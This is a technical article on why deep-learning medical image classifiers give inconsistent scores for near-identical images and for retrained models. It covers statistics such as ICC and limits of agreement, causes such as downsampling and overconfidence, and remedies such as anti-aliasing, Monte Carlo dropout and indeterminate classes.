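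Converting the scores to logits removes the upper and lower bounds of the scale but exaggerates unimportant changes. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.3 to the logit, while a rise from 0.45 to 0.55 adds only 0.4, even though only the second crosses a threshold of 0.5. Keeping the original scores and calculating separate limits for low, middle and high averages is usually more helpful. The combined score also hides some differences, because a photograph that is certainly indeterminate and one that is equally likely to be normal or precancer both score 1 and would look the same on the plot.

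Narrow limits don't show that a classifier is right. In *Assessing generalizability of an AI-based visual test for cervical cancer screening*, Ahmed, Egemen and colleagues (2024) studied the same line of cervical classifiers as in Zambia, with the same score from 0 to 2. They used Galaxy J8 photographs from Bolivia, Brazil, Cameroon, El Salvador, Kenya and Thailand.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUC, normal against the rest | AUC, precancer against the rest | Limits of agreement |
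|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cameras | Original cameras | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Original cameras | Galaxy J8, six countries | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Original cameras and Galaxy J8 from five countries | Galaxy J8, Bolivia | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.42 |

On the unfamiliar phone, the original model was barely better than guessing, yet its limits were narrower than those of the more accurate model tested on the Bolivian photographs. It never classified a photograph as normal, so it could not switch a woman's result between normal and precancer. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that a change of device left repeatability relatively unaffected. That reading is generous, because the limits widened by half and a model that hardly distinguishes between patients can easily give similar scores to repeat images of one patient.

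Their retraining experiment shows the same problem. They added phone photographs to the training images in steps and tested each new model on 230 other women. After they added 13 women with precancer, 26 normal cases and 26 indeterminate cases, no woman moved between normal and precancer, but the model misclassified 65.7% of cases. After they added 70 women with precancer and a matching number of others, misclassifications fell to 27.8%, while 1.9% of women moved between normal and precancer. A team that compared these two models only on moves between normal and precancer would have picked the less accurate one, so repeatability and accuracy should be measured together on the same patients.

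Across all the retrained models, between 0% and 2.4% of women moved between normal and precancer, close to the 2.5% in Zambia. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the rate is stable, because at most five or six women moved in any one test, and 38% of the women in the six-country collection had precancer or cancer, compared with 8% in Zambia. The limits of agreement are also hard to compare with those from other studies, because Ahmed and colleagues plotted the largest difference among all of a woman's photographs. If the errors are normally distributed, the largest difference among three photographs is on average 1.5 times the difference between two.

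### Comparing the error with the spread between patients

A difference of 0.1 between repeat scores matters less if patients' scores range from 0 to 1 than if they all lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between patients:

ICC = σ²(between patients) / (σ²(between patients) + σ²(within patients))

With two images per patient, a common estimate of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is (B − W) / (B + W), where B and W are the mean squares between and within patients from an analysis of variance. An ICC of 1 means that repeat images of a patient always get the same score.

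Hosny, Parmar and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning for lung cancer prognostication*, report an ICC of 0.91 for a network that predicts two-year survival from CT scans of patients with lung cancer. The network is not a diagnostic classifier, but the repeat scans came close to ideal conditions. Each of 32 patients had two scans within 15 minutes, with the same settings and in a similar position. With so few patients, the estimate is imprecise, and a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.82 to 0.96.

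The chest radiograph program can have an ICC of 0.83 to 0.90 and still have limits of agreement of ±30 points, because the ICC depends on how much the patients differ as well as on the model. Suppose each patient's repeat scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the patients' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. The ICC is then 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.90, and the limits of agreement are ±0.28. If the same model scores more similar patients, whose averages have a standard deviation of only 0.1, the ICC falls to 0.50 but the limits stay at ±0.28. A study can therefore raise its ICC by including many obviously healthy and obviously sick people. For the same reason, ICCs of 0.91 for the CT model and 0.83 for the radiograph program don't show that the CT model is more repeatable.

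Other correlations can stay high even when scores change. In the CT study, a clinician marks the centre of the tumour, and the software cuts out a 50 mm cube around it. Hosny and colleagues moved these marks at random to imitate different clinicians and found a rank correlation of 0.88 between the resulting scores. A rank correlation measures only whether patients stay in the same order. If a second clinician's marks raised every score by 0.10, the correlation would be 1, even though some patients would cross the threshold. Some versions of the ICC are also unaffected by such a constant shift, so a report should state that it uses the version for absolute agreement.

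None of these statistics determines how much disagreement is acceptable. One useful benchmark is how much doctors' readings change between the same pairs of images. *Short-term Reproducibility of Pulmonary Nodule and Mass Detection in Chest Radiographs* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2019) compared radiologists with four detection networks on repeat radiographs taken within a short period. If radiologists' readings of a faint nodule also change, the image is probably part of the problem, but if only the network's output changes, improving or replacing the network is the more promising remedy.

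### Simulating repeat images

When repeat images are scarce, a team can use software to rotate, flip or blur existing images, or to change their brightness or contrast. This costs almost nothing, exposes nobody to radiation and lets the team vary one factor at a time, but it covers only the changes that somebody thought to include.

The researchers tested the chest radiograph program on both real and simulated repeats. Simulated shifts, rotations and distortions of position gave ICCs of 0.984 and 0.996, while the real repeats gave 0.83 to 0.90. The share of variance due to repetition, which is 1 minus the ICC, was at most 1.6% for the simulated changes in position but at least 10% for the real repeats, more than six times as much. Moving a finished radiograph a few pixels does not reproduce what happens when a patient breathes in less deeply or stands at a different angle to the detector.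 Blurring and sharpening came closer to the real repeats, with ICCs of 0.872 and 0.968.

Skin-lesion classifiers also did worse on real repeat photographs than on altered copies of the same image. Young and colleagues had more than one photograph for 79 lesions in their telemedicine test set. Their main model, which matched dermatologists in accuracy, put photographs of 24 of these lesions (30%) on different sides of the threshold. When the researchers instead rotated, flipped, brightened or darkened the images, or changed their contrast, 16 of 101 lesions (16%) changed class at least once. The real photographs could differ in angle and magnification, and clinics in the study typically photographed lesions both with and without a dermoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. The model's classifications would probably agree more often on photographs taken under matched conditions,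 so the 30% is not a measure of strict repeatability.

The simulated changes usually moved the score very little. Across three test sets, the median change in the predicted probability of melanoma was 0.014. Even so, some lesions in every test set changed class. The median does not show what happens to patients whose scores lie near the threshold or to the few whose scores jump. The share of lesions that change class at least once is also a flawed measure, because it can only rise as the researchers try more rotations and brightness levels. Reporting each type of change separately makes the result easier to compare and shows which type causes lesions to change class.

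Bone-age models are another example. They estimate the maturity of a child's skeleton from a hand radiograph, and doctors compare the estimate with the child's actual age. Santomartino, Putman and colleagues (2024), in *16Bit Deep Learning Bone Age Model (RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Challenge winner)*, tested the winner of a 2017 competition run by the Radiological Society of North America. They rotated and flipped the radiographs, changed brightness and contrast, lowered the resolution and inverted the pixels, which a faulty DICOM converter can also do. Many of these changes significantly increased the model's errors. In the one of two image collections that recorded the children's ages, they also caused more clinically significant errors, which the researchers identified by checking whether the estimate was more than two standard deviations from the child's age.

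Users can also change a result without changing the image. The bone-age program requires the user to enter the child's sex, and *Stress-Testing Deep Learning Models* also examined how predictions varied with user input. A repeat study that fills in such fields automatically will miss the effect of typing errors.

Training on altered images does not guarantee consistent scores. *Iterations on a Classic* (2024) describes a later bone-age model that had an average error of 5.6 months on altered radiographs, compared with a published 6.8 months for the earlier winner. But the developers used the same set of alterations in training and testing, so the result may not carry over to other alterations. Young and colleagues also trained their models on rotated and otherwise altered images, but rotating a test image could still change the predicted class. Average error also does not measure consistency.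 If a child's bone age is 120 months and the model estimates 114 from one radiograph and 126 from the next, the average error is only 6 months, but the two estimates are a year apart.

Some simulated changes are also unrealistically harsh. A horizontal flip makes a chest radiograph look as if the heart were on the right, and rotating a photograph can leave black corners that no camera would produce. A classifier that fails on such images may still do well in a clinic.

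Real repeat images include only the lighting, devices and operators present during the study, and they rarely show which difference changed a score. If the second photograph is darker, slightly blurred and taken from further left, any of these could be responsible. A team can combine real and simulated repeats by first measuring how much brightness, focus and position vary between its real pairs. It can then use software to alter one factor at a time within that range and record the smallest change that moves each image's score across the threshold. If the scores of real pairs still fall on opposite sides of the threshold much more often than those of simulated pairs, something that the software did not imitate is changing the scores.

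## Why near-identical images score differently and what reduces it

Two photographs of the same cervix always differ slightly in their pixel values, but the score often barely changes. When the score jumps from 0.01 to 0.98, the network is very sensitive to a difference a person would overlook, and the best remedy depends on what that difference was.

### From a pixel change to a score change

Let d₁, d₂ and so on be the changes in the pixel values from one photograph to the next. If they are small, the logit z changes by approximately

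Δz ≈ g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + gₙdₙ

Each g is the slope of the logit for one pixel value, and together the slopes make up the gradient. The sigmoid then turns the change in the logit into a change in the score s:

Δs ≈ s(1 − s) × Δz

A small change in the logit changes the score s by about s(1 − s) times as much. This factor is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but only 0.02 at 0.98, so small logit changes mostly matter for patients with scores near the middle of the scale.

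The logits of the two cervical photographs are 8.5 apart, a much larger difference than rounding error could plausibly cause. *Fully Automated AI-Based Lymph Node Measurements in Chest CT* describes a model that outlines lymph nodes, which the researchers ran on three computers, on both the GPU and the CPU. The probabilities for the same scans differed by at most 0.004, and the final measurements were identical. The two cervical scores differ by more than 240 times that maximum.

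Such a gap can arise partly because an image has so many pixels. The cervical network receives 196,608 numbers per photograph. Suppose that every slope has a size of 0.011, so that turning one value from black to white moves the logit by 0.011. Changing every value by a single brightness level, 1/255, in whichever direction raises the logit would then raise it by 196,608 × 0.011 / 255, or 8.5. That is enough to turn a score of 0.01 into 0.98, with a change to the image that nobody could see. If the same changes go up and down at random, most of them cancel out and the logit typically moves by only about 0.02.

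Adversarial examples are images altered by using the gradient to choose whether to brighten or darken each pixel. They prove that the score changes very steeply in some directions. A second photograph is very unlikely to contain such a pattern by chance, so adversarial examples are little help in estimating how often scores jump in a clinic. But moving a lamp or tilting the camera changes thousands of pixels together, and those changes don't cancel out as random noise does.

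The formula for Δz holds only for small changes. For a larger difference between photographs A and B, the exact total comes from adding up the slopes along the way:

z(B) − z(A) = ∫₀¹ g(A + t(B − A)) · (B − A) dt

A developer can align the two photographs, blend them in 100 steps from A to B and plot the logit at each step. A steady climb means that the network responds gradually to the whole difference. A sudden jump suggests that the two photographs lie on either side of a narrow boundary, but does not prove it, because the blends are not real photographs.

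### Small shifts and downsampling

Moving the camera slightly shifts the cervix within the frame. A convolution handles this well because its output shifts with the image. The problem is downsampling, in which the network shrinks its internal grid to save computation and combine information from a wider area (Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak, 2026, *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*). DenseNet121 halves the grid five times, reducing a 256 by 256 pixel image to 8 by 8 positions.

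A row of six values shows the problem. Max pooling, a common form of downsampling, keeps the larger value of each pair:

| Shift to the right | Row before pooling | Row after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 |
| One position | 0 0 0 1 1 0 | 0 1 1 |
| Two positions | 0 0 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 |

A shift of two moves the pooled pattern one place along, but a shift of one changes the pattern itself, so every later layer receives different input. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) found the same periodic effect in VGG, an older type of convolutional network. Accuracy rose and fell as the image moved, with a period equal to the size of the pooling window.

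*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reported that a fixed one-pixel change altered the output of networks of that time in about 30% of cases. Newer networks are more stable. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) cropped 1,000 ImageNet images slightly and shifted the crop window by one pixel, which imitates a tiny turn of the camera. They recorded how often a random shift changed the predicted class and how often at least one possible shift did.

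| Network | Accuracy | Class changed by a random shift | Class changed by the worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 5.5% | 13.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 2.1% | 5.7% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 2.4% | 6.6% |
| AFC, with anti-aliased layers | 74.9% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82.4% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

Like the ImageNet results for image decoding, these rates may not carry over to a two-class medical model. A developer can check a medical model by moving the crop one pixel at a time across 32 positions and plotting the score. A repeating pattern suggests that downsampling is causing the score changes.

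Training on a huge image collection does not guarantee stable classifications. DINOv2 was trained this way, yet one in 42 random one-pixel shifts changed its classification. Augmentation, which means training on shifted, rotated or flipped copies of the images, does not guarantee stability either. Lemay and colleagues trained knee models on radiographs that the software flipped half the time, but flipping the test radiographs still changed the grade their five-grade model gave in 25% of cases. Singh and colleagues point out that augmentation does not change the downsampling itself.

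Anti-aliased layers make scores less sensitive to small shifts in the image. They slightly blur the network's internal grid of values before shrinking it, so the result depends less on which positions are sampled. If a row alternates 0 1 0 1 0 1, keeping every second value gives either all zeros or all ones, depending on the shift. Averaging neighbours first gives 0.5 everywhere, regardless of the shift. But too much blur would remove fine detail that the diagnosis may need.

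Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, rebuilt a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of patches) with anti-aliased layers. The share of ImageNet images that kept their class after a random whole-pixel shift rose from 91.4% to 99.5%, while accuracy went from 82.0% to 81.8%. A rival method that chooses sampling positions from the image content reached 100% for whole-pixel shifts but 94.0% for half-pixel shifts, where the anti-aliased layers reached 99.4%. Singh and colleagues report 100% consistency for their downsampling method on three datasets of very small images.

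These tests used wrap-around shifts, in which pixels that leave on the right come back in on the left. Real cameras don't produce such shifts. The AFC network in the table never changes its answer under wrap-around shifts, but realistic one-pixel shifts changed 1.0% of its predicted classes. The wrap-around test therefore overstates the network's consistency, though it is still much more consistent than ResNet-50.

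Crop selection needs no retraining. The software uses a fixed rule to assign a number to every possible crop of an image, then sends only the crop with the highest number to the network. After a small shift, the rule usually picks the same part of the scene, so the network receives identical pixels. Shifman and Weiss show that even an arbitrary rule works, as long as it depends only on the pixels inside the crop. Accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points for DINOv2 and 4.5 for ConvNeXt-L.

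Crop selection should suit a cervical program, where a detection network already picks the crop and may place the box slightly differently each time. But it relies on the pixels staying the same, and neither it nor anti-aliasing can undo pixel changes caused by different lighting or viewing angles.

### Incidental features

A network can also learn to use image features unrelated to the disease. Desai and colleagues warn that a cervical classifier may pick up chance peculiarities of the clinic or camera behind its training images. For example, if most of the precancer photographs came from a clinic with a bright ring light, the network could learn to associate a bright reflection with precancer. In a new patient, the reflection may move or disappear from one photograph to the next, which changes the score even though the cervix has not changed.

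To find which region causes the difference, a developer can align the two photographs, copy one region at a time from B into A, and recompute the logit each time. If a patch of glare on the speculum accounts for 6 of the 8.5-logit difference, the network depends on the glare. The pasted edge can also affect the logit, so the developer should also paste patches that ought to make no difference. If the test confirms that the network depends on glare, the team can mask the speculum, crop more tightly, or collect photographs in which glare is equally common in both classes.

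For differences that affect the whole image, such as brightness, simulated changes matched to real pairs work better. For example, *Interpretable Retinal Disease Prediction Using Biology-Informed Heterogeneous Graph Representations* (2025) shifted and rotated retinal scans, changed their brightness and contrast, and added a gradual change in intensity towards the edge. It adjusted the strength of each change until the simulated differences looked like those between real repeat scans.

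### Overconfidence and doubtful cases

Standard training also makes networks more sensitive, so that a small change in an image can change its score sharply. Raising the score of a correctly classified precancer from 0.98 to 0.999 still lowers its cross-entropy loss, from 0.020 to 0.001. Once a network classifies its training images correctly, multiplying all its logits by a constant greater than 1 lowers the loss further and multiplies the logits' gradient with respect to the image by the same constant. Lemay and colleagues argue that such training discourages scores such as 0.5. In their tests, scores for images of the same patient differed most near the class boundaries, where the networks tended to give scores that favored one class or the other instead of intermediate scores.

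Dividing every logit by a constant greater than 1 reduces this steepness, and developers can choose the constant on the validation set to calibrate the scores. With a constant of 4, scores of 0.01 and 0.98 become 0.24 and 0.73, still on opposite sides of 0.5. A large enough constant can make the limits of agreement arbitrarily narrow without changing any classification, as long as developers adjust the threshold in the same way as the scores.

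Doubtful labels can also make similar images score differently. If experts label half the images of a certain kind positive, the average loss for those images at a score of s is −½ ln(s) − ½ ln(1 − s), which is smallest when s is 0.5. A network that had learned only the general pattern would therefore give them all about 0.5. But a network with millions of weights can instead memorise the label of each training image, including labels decided by chance. The boundary between the classes then separates some images that look alike.

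Training a network without doubtful images does not teach it to give them middling scores. Desai and colleagues report that algorithms without a category for equivocal cervical images made "extremely erratic predictions" on them. Lemay and colleagues used only images labelled normal or precancer for their binary cervical models, which left out a third of the collection. The models' 23% disagreement rate between photographs could well be higher among all the women a clinic sees.

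To find out how much doubtful cases contribute, a team can ask several experts to label the test images independently. If the experts disagree about most of the patients whose class changes, better labels or a separate category for doubtful cases should help. If class changes are just as common among patients the experts agree on, the more likely cause is an incidental feature such as a shift or a reflection.

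### Monte Carlo dropout on four diagnostic tasks

Dropout switches off a random part of a network at each step of training, which makes it harder for the network to rely on any single feature. Developers normally turn it off for inference. With Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, run the same image through the network many times with different parts switched off each time, and average the results.

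In the toy classifier from the first section, the logit was 200 × (x − 0.50), and photographs with brightness 0.48 and 0.52 scored 0.02 and 0.98. Suppose that switching off different parts of the network moves the boundary from 0.50 to anywhere between 0.44 and 0.56. A third of the thinned networks then score the darker photograph close to 1, and two thirds score the brighter one close to 1, so the average scores are 0.33 and 0.67. Averaging shrinks the gap between the scores by almost two thirds, but the photographs still fall in different classes. Averaging reduces class changes only if it smooths out irregularities in the boundary.

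Lemay and colleagues tested whether it does so in practice. They trained four types of model on each of four tasks, with and without dropout, for a total of 32 models. Binary models distinguished two classes and multi-class models three to five. Ordinal models split the grading into a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "worse than normal?" and "worse than indeterminate?". Regression models estimated severity as a single number. For the dropout models, the researchers averaged 50 runs per image. The results for the binary models, with the limits of agreement given as a fraction of the score range, were as follows.

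| Task | Images compared | Disagreement rate between images | Limits of agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee osteoarthritis | A radiograph and its mirror image | 5% → 2% | 0.27 → 0.11 | 95% → 95% |
| Cervical precancer | Two photographs from one visit | 23% → 13% | 0.68 → 0.33 | 73% → 75% |
| Breast density | Different standard mammogram views | 22% → 19% | 0.58 → 0.48 | 84% → 85% |
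| Retinopathy of prematurity | Different parts of the retina | 31% → 25% | 0.88 → 0.55 | 81% → 85% |

Only the cervical task compared true near-duplicates. The public knee collection had one radiograph per knee and visit, so the researchers compared each image with its mirror image. A model that averages its scores for the two would pass this test perfectly, even if its scores differed between two exposures of the same knee. The mammogram task compared two views of the same breast from different directions. The retinal models, for an eye disease of premature babies, were trained only on images of the central retina but also had to score images of the sides.

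Across the binary, multi-class and ordinal models, Monte Carlo dropout lowered the disagreement rate by an average of 7 percentage points and narrowed the limits of agreement by an average of 16. Excluding the flipped knees barely changed these averages, which became 7 and 17. The reductions were larger for the three cervical classification models, at 11 and 28 points.

The narrower limits alone would be weak evidence. Halving every score's distance from 0.5 would have cut the binary cervical model's limits from 0.68 to 0.34, almost exactly what dropout achieved, but would have left the disagreement rate at 23%. Dropout lowered that rate to 13%, which is more persuasive. Lemay and colleagues also report that the scores still covered a similar range, so dropout had not simply moved them towards the middle.

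Regression models gave mixed results:

| Task | Disagreement rate between images | Limits of agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee osteoarthritis | 19% → 14% | 0.16 → 0.07 | 70% → 61% |
| Cervical precancer | 31% → 19% | 0.29 → 0.16 | 44% → 43% |
| Breast density | 39% → 40% | 0.21 → 0.21 | 70% → 67% |
| Retinopathy of prematurity | 16% → 47% | 0.33 → 0.33 | 86% → 79% |

The knee model became more repeatable but lost nine points of accuracy. The retinal model's disagreement rate almost tripled while its limits stayed the same, so checking only the limits would have missed that failure. Regression models without dropout were often already more repeatable than multi-class models, so they had less to gain.

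The researchers trained each model only once, so chance differences between training runs could have produced some of the gains. Chance is unlikely to explain all the gains, because the disagreement rate fell in 11 of the 12 comparisons between classification models and was unchanged in the other.

### How many runs, and how to keep them deterministic

Repeatability stopped improving after about 20 runs per image because more runs reduce only the variation that random dropout adds, not the variation between photographs. For example, if differences between photographs make a patient's score vary with a standard deviation of 0.10 and dropout adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.15 to each run, the standard deviation of the average over N runs is √(0.10² + 0.15²/N). This is 0.180 for one run, 0.105 for 20 and 0.102 for 50.

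That randomness also makes the model non-deterministic. In the same example, two averages of 20 runs on one image file would differ by up to about 0.09 in 95% of cases. A fixed random seed helps only if the software resets it before every image, because otherwise a patient's score depends on how many other images the program has scored since it started. It is safer to draw 20 dropout patterns once, save them with the weights and apply the same 20 to every image. The model is then a fixed ensemble of 20 thinned networks and can pass the exact-match test for determinism. Inference takes up to 20 times as much computation, although a GPU can process many of the runs together.

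Where even that is too slow, training with dropout and turning it off for inference may still help. This made all four of Lemay and colleagues' multi-class models more repeatable. Ahmed, Befano and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducible and clinically translatable deep neural networks for cervical screening*, found the same in a larger collection of 17,013 images from 9,462 women. They trained models with many combinations of settings and used quadratically weighted kappa to measure agreement between predictions for photographs of the same woman. Average kappa was 0.66 without dropout, 0.73 with dropout in training only and 0.76 with Monte Carlo dropout.

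An ensemble averages several networks that developers have trained separately. It needs no random numbers at inference, but it multiplies the cost of training. If the repeat errors of M networks each have variance σ² and a correlation of ρ with one another, the error of their average has variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

With a correlation of 0.5 between networks, averaging five of them reduces the standard deviation by 23%, and averaging more can't reduce it by more than 29%. If glare misleads all the networks in the same way, averaging won't help. Neither cervical study compared ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout, so they aren't evidence that either method works better.

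### Averaging several images

Averaging the scores from several photographs of the same patient reduces the effect of differences between the photographs. Suppose a patient's scores vary around 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the threshold is 0.5. A single photograph gives a negative result 25% of the time, and two photographs disagree 38% of the time. If the clinic averages the scores from three photographs with independent errors, the chance of a negative result falls to 12%, and two such averages disagree 22% of the time. The gain is smaller if all three photographs have the same fault, such as poor focus.

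*Fully automated deep learning MAPSE* tested a program that measures heart movement on ultrasound. When different operators scanned the same patients, the program's measurements agreed slightly more closely than manual ones did, possibly because the program averaged over several heartbeats while the manual method used only one. The program measures a distance and does not make a diagnosis, so the result is only indirect evidence for classifiers.

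Averaging two scores can hide a severe conflict between them. Scores of 0.01 and 0.98 average 0.495, which would be reported as an ordinary negative at a threshold of 0.5. A better rule is to take another photograph or refer the patient whenever two scores differ by more than a set amount. Taking the highest score instead of the average would find more disease but also cause more false alarms. With either the average or the highest score, the team must choose a new threshold, because the one it set for single images no longer gives the same sensitivity and specificity.

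### An indeterminate class

A third class between normal and precancer gives the model a label for doubtful images. Ahmed and colleagues compared binary and three-class models with otherwise identical settings. Below, "severe error" means that the model called a precancer normal or a normal cervix precancer.

| Model | Women moving between normal and precancer | Limits of agreement | Severe errors |
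|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 12.5% | 0.62 | 21.8% |
| Binary, Monte Carlo dropout | 11.1% | 0.37 | 25.7% |
| Three-class | 1.0% | 0.47 | 5.9% |
| Three-class, Monte Carlo dropout | 0.7% | 0.24 | 3.4% |

Adding the indeterminate class reduced moves between normal and precancer far more than dropout did. For the binary model, dropout narrowed the limits by 41%, but the disagreement rate hardly fell and severe errors became more common. The model missed fewer precancers (27%, down from 32%) but raised more false alarms (26%, up from 21%). This is a much weaker result than the fall from 23% to 13% that Lemay and colleagues found. The two studies share researchers and some image sources, so they are not independent tests. They suggest that the benefit of dropout for a binary model depends heavily on the training data and settings.

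However, the comparison makes the three-class models look better than they are, because the table's second column leaves out women who move from normal to indeterminate, and a precancer that the model calls indeterminate does not count as a severe error. Adding a class also adds a boundary that results can cross. In the study by Lemay and colleagues, 38% of women changed class in some way with the three-class cervical model, compared with 23% with the binary one. In *Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy including HPV genotyping*, the classifier called 29% of first photographs indeterminate, and most class changes were between neighbouring classes.

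The third class, indeterminate, helps if the clinic responds to that result by repeating the photograph or referring the woman to a specialist, because a move from normal to indeterminate then leads to an extra check instead of a missed lesion. It makes no difference to her if the clinic treats indeterminate results exactly like normal ones.

Repeatability also depends on how a model learns the order of the classes. Ahmed and colleagues got the most repeatable results with a loss function based on weighted kappa. Its average kappa between photographs was 0.78, compared with 0.73 for cross-entropy. CORAL, an ordinal method that Lemay and colleagues had also used, reached only 0.68, so training a model on the order of the classes does not by itself ensure better repeatability.

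### Penalising inconsistent scores without losing accuracy

Developers can also train for repeatability directly. A consistency loss adds a penalty when two photographs A and B of the same patient get different scores:

total loss = cross-entropy + λ × (s(A) − s(B))²

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. Lemay and colleagues trained on all of each patient's photographs, with one label per patient, but none of their loss functions compared the photographs' scores with each other. Real pairs are better than altered copies for training with this penalty, as they are for testing.

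If the penalty weight λ is too large, training favours a model that gives every image the same score. Such a model is perfectly repeatable but has an AUC of 0.5. For example, a network that gives every image 0.5 has a cross-entropy of 0.693 and no penalty. Suppose a useful network has a cross-entropy of 0.40 and an average squared difference of 0.05 between paired scores. Its total loss is 0.40 + 0.05λ, which exceeds 0.693 when λ is above about 5.9.

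A team can fall into a milder form of this trap with any remedy. Raising the threshold to 0.999 would almost eliminate disagreement by making almost every result negative, but it would also miss most of the disease. Before trying a remedy, the team should set the minimum sensitivity and specificity it will accept. It can then compare disagreement rates among the models that meet both. Ahmed and colleagues removed the least repeatable settings first and checked accuracy afterwards. That worked for them because they kept many candidates, but a repeatable and useless model would have passed their first stage.

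### Standardising how staff take the images

Making the images more alike can reduce score differences without changing the network. A clinic can use one camera model, fix the distance and lighting, and have software reject photographs that are blurred or don't show the cervix properly. Desai and colleagues list blur, noise, resolution, colour, angle and glare as parts of image quality, but note that they don't all affect the classifier equally and that researchers are still working out the minimum standard. A drawback of strict filtering is that a woman whose photographs are all rejected gets no result.

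Robots standardise image capture the most. *Autonomous robotic ultrasound scanning system* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a robotic arm that presses an ultrasound probe against the body with a constant force of 2 newtons, keeps the target centred in the image and selects the image with the largest cross-section. The paper compares the robot with eight physicians, four of them experts, mostly on phantoms (artificial models of body parts). On a tumour phantom, the robot's force varied by 11% of its average, compared with 20% to 50% for the physicians. The robot's measurements of thyroid volume varied by 1%, and the physicians' by 3% to 13%.

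The test of diagnostic scores was much less informative. The robot and each physician scanned one benign nodule in a thyroid phantom ten times, and ThyNet, a classifier that combines three networks, estimated the probability that it was cancerous.

| Operator | Average score | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.29 |
| Experts | 0.004 to 0.009 | 0.004 to 0.019 | 0.97 to 2.01 |
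| Non-experts | 0.002 to 0.007 | 0.002 to 0.012 | 0.74 to 1.60 |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the average, and it exaggerates tiny differences when the average is close to zero. One of the non-experts had a standard deviation of 0.002, lower than the robot's, although Lin and colleagues state that the robot had the lowest standard deviation too. More importantly, every score was close to 0.01 and every image came out as benign, so the robot had no disagreement to reduce. When they tested the robot on a living person, the researchers measured only contact force.

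The results for force and volume make it plausible that a robot would also make a classifier's scores more stable. To show this, researchers would need to scan many patients repeatedly with the robot and with each physician, include some patients whose nodules score close to the threshold, and count how many nodules change class in each case. A clinic that photographs cervixes could run the same comparison for far less money, using a phone in a fixed holder and the same phone held by a nurse.

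## How much retraining changes individual results

When the manufacturer retrains a classifier, a patient's result can change even if the clinic standardises its photographs. Retraining on the same images usually produces a model with almost the same accuracy but partly different mistakes. On a standard set of everyday photographs, the share of images that two such models classify differently is roughly equal to each model's error rate, so two models that are each 90% accurate differ on about one image in ten.

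### Where the randomness comes from

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, describe the main random parts of training:

- The program gives random initial values to all weights that have no preset value. A medical model that starts from ImageNet weights usually still needs a new last layer with random weights.
- It shuffles the images and adjusts the weights after each small batch, so a different order leads to different adjustments.
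- Augmentation and dropout add random changes to the images and the network.
- Some GPU operations round differently from run to run.

A random seed is a starting number that determines a sequence of random draws. Fixing the seeds makes the initial weights, image order, augmentation and dropout repeat exactly. The GPU's rounding still varies between runs unless the developer also switches to deterministic operations.

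Summers and Dinneen tested how small a difference in training is enough to produce a different model. They trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10, 60,000 small photographs in ten everyday classes, with every source of randomness fixed. They then repeated the training after changing a single weight by the smallest step that single precision allows (e.g. from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313). The accuracy of the two networks differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the training images, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training, their accuracies were almost equal, at 90.0% and 90.1%, but their weights were very different.

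A simplified calculation for one weight shows how such a tiny difference can grow. Each training step subtracts the slope of the loss, multiplied by a learning rate η, from the weight. If two runs differ by a small amount δ before a step, the difference afterwards is approximately

δ′ ≈ (1 − ηH) × δ

H is the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes. The difference shrinks where the loss curves gently upwards and grows where it curves downwards. If it grows by 20% per step, a difference of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ reaches 0.04 after 100 steps. The loss of a linear model never curves downwards, and Summers and Dinneen found that a one-bit change hardly affected the training of linear models.

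They also trained 100 networks for each source of randomness, varying only that source. Whichever source they varied, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25 percentage points, and two networks disagreed on about 10.5% to 10.7% of the test images on average. Varying only the GPU's rounding caused about as much disagreement as starting from new weights. Correcting one label in a training set may therefore change as many patients' results as choosing a new seed.

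### Evidence from repeated training

In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, Morin and Willetts (2020) trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10, 50 times with the same seeds and 50 times with different ones. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.020 with fixed seeds and 0.027 with varied seeds. They attribute about 74% of the variation to the GPU, which is the ratio of these standard deviations. The GPU's share is 55% when calculated from variances, which can be added across sources of variation, unlike standard deviations.

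The size of the variation is also doubtful. A standard deviation of 0.020 in accuracy is 2 percentage points, about eight times what Summers and Dinneen later found on the same photographs. The paper gives a standard deviation of 0.003 for the loss, so the two figures may be swapped. If so, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.3 percentage points, close to Summers and Dinneen's result.

Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, 2021) isolated the GPU's effect more cleanly. They trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 five times under each set of conditions and measured churn. With nothing held constant, churn on an ordinary processor (CPU) was 7.96%.

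| Held constant | Churn on CPU | Churn on GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 5.74% | 5.85% |
| Image order and augmentation | 7.87% | 7.73% |
| All of these | 0% | 3.70% |

With everything fixed, training on the CPU produced identical weights even after 10,000 steps, but on the GPU the weights diverged within 100 steps. Average accuracy stayed between 91.5% and 91.8% in all these conditions, whether churn was 0% or almost 8%, so it could not be used to detect churn.

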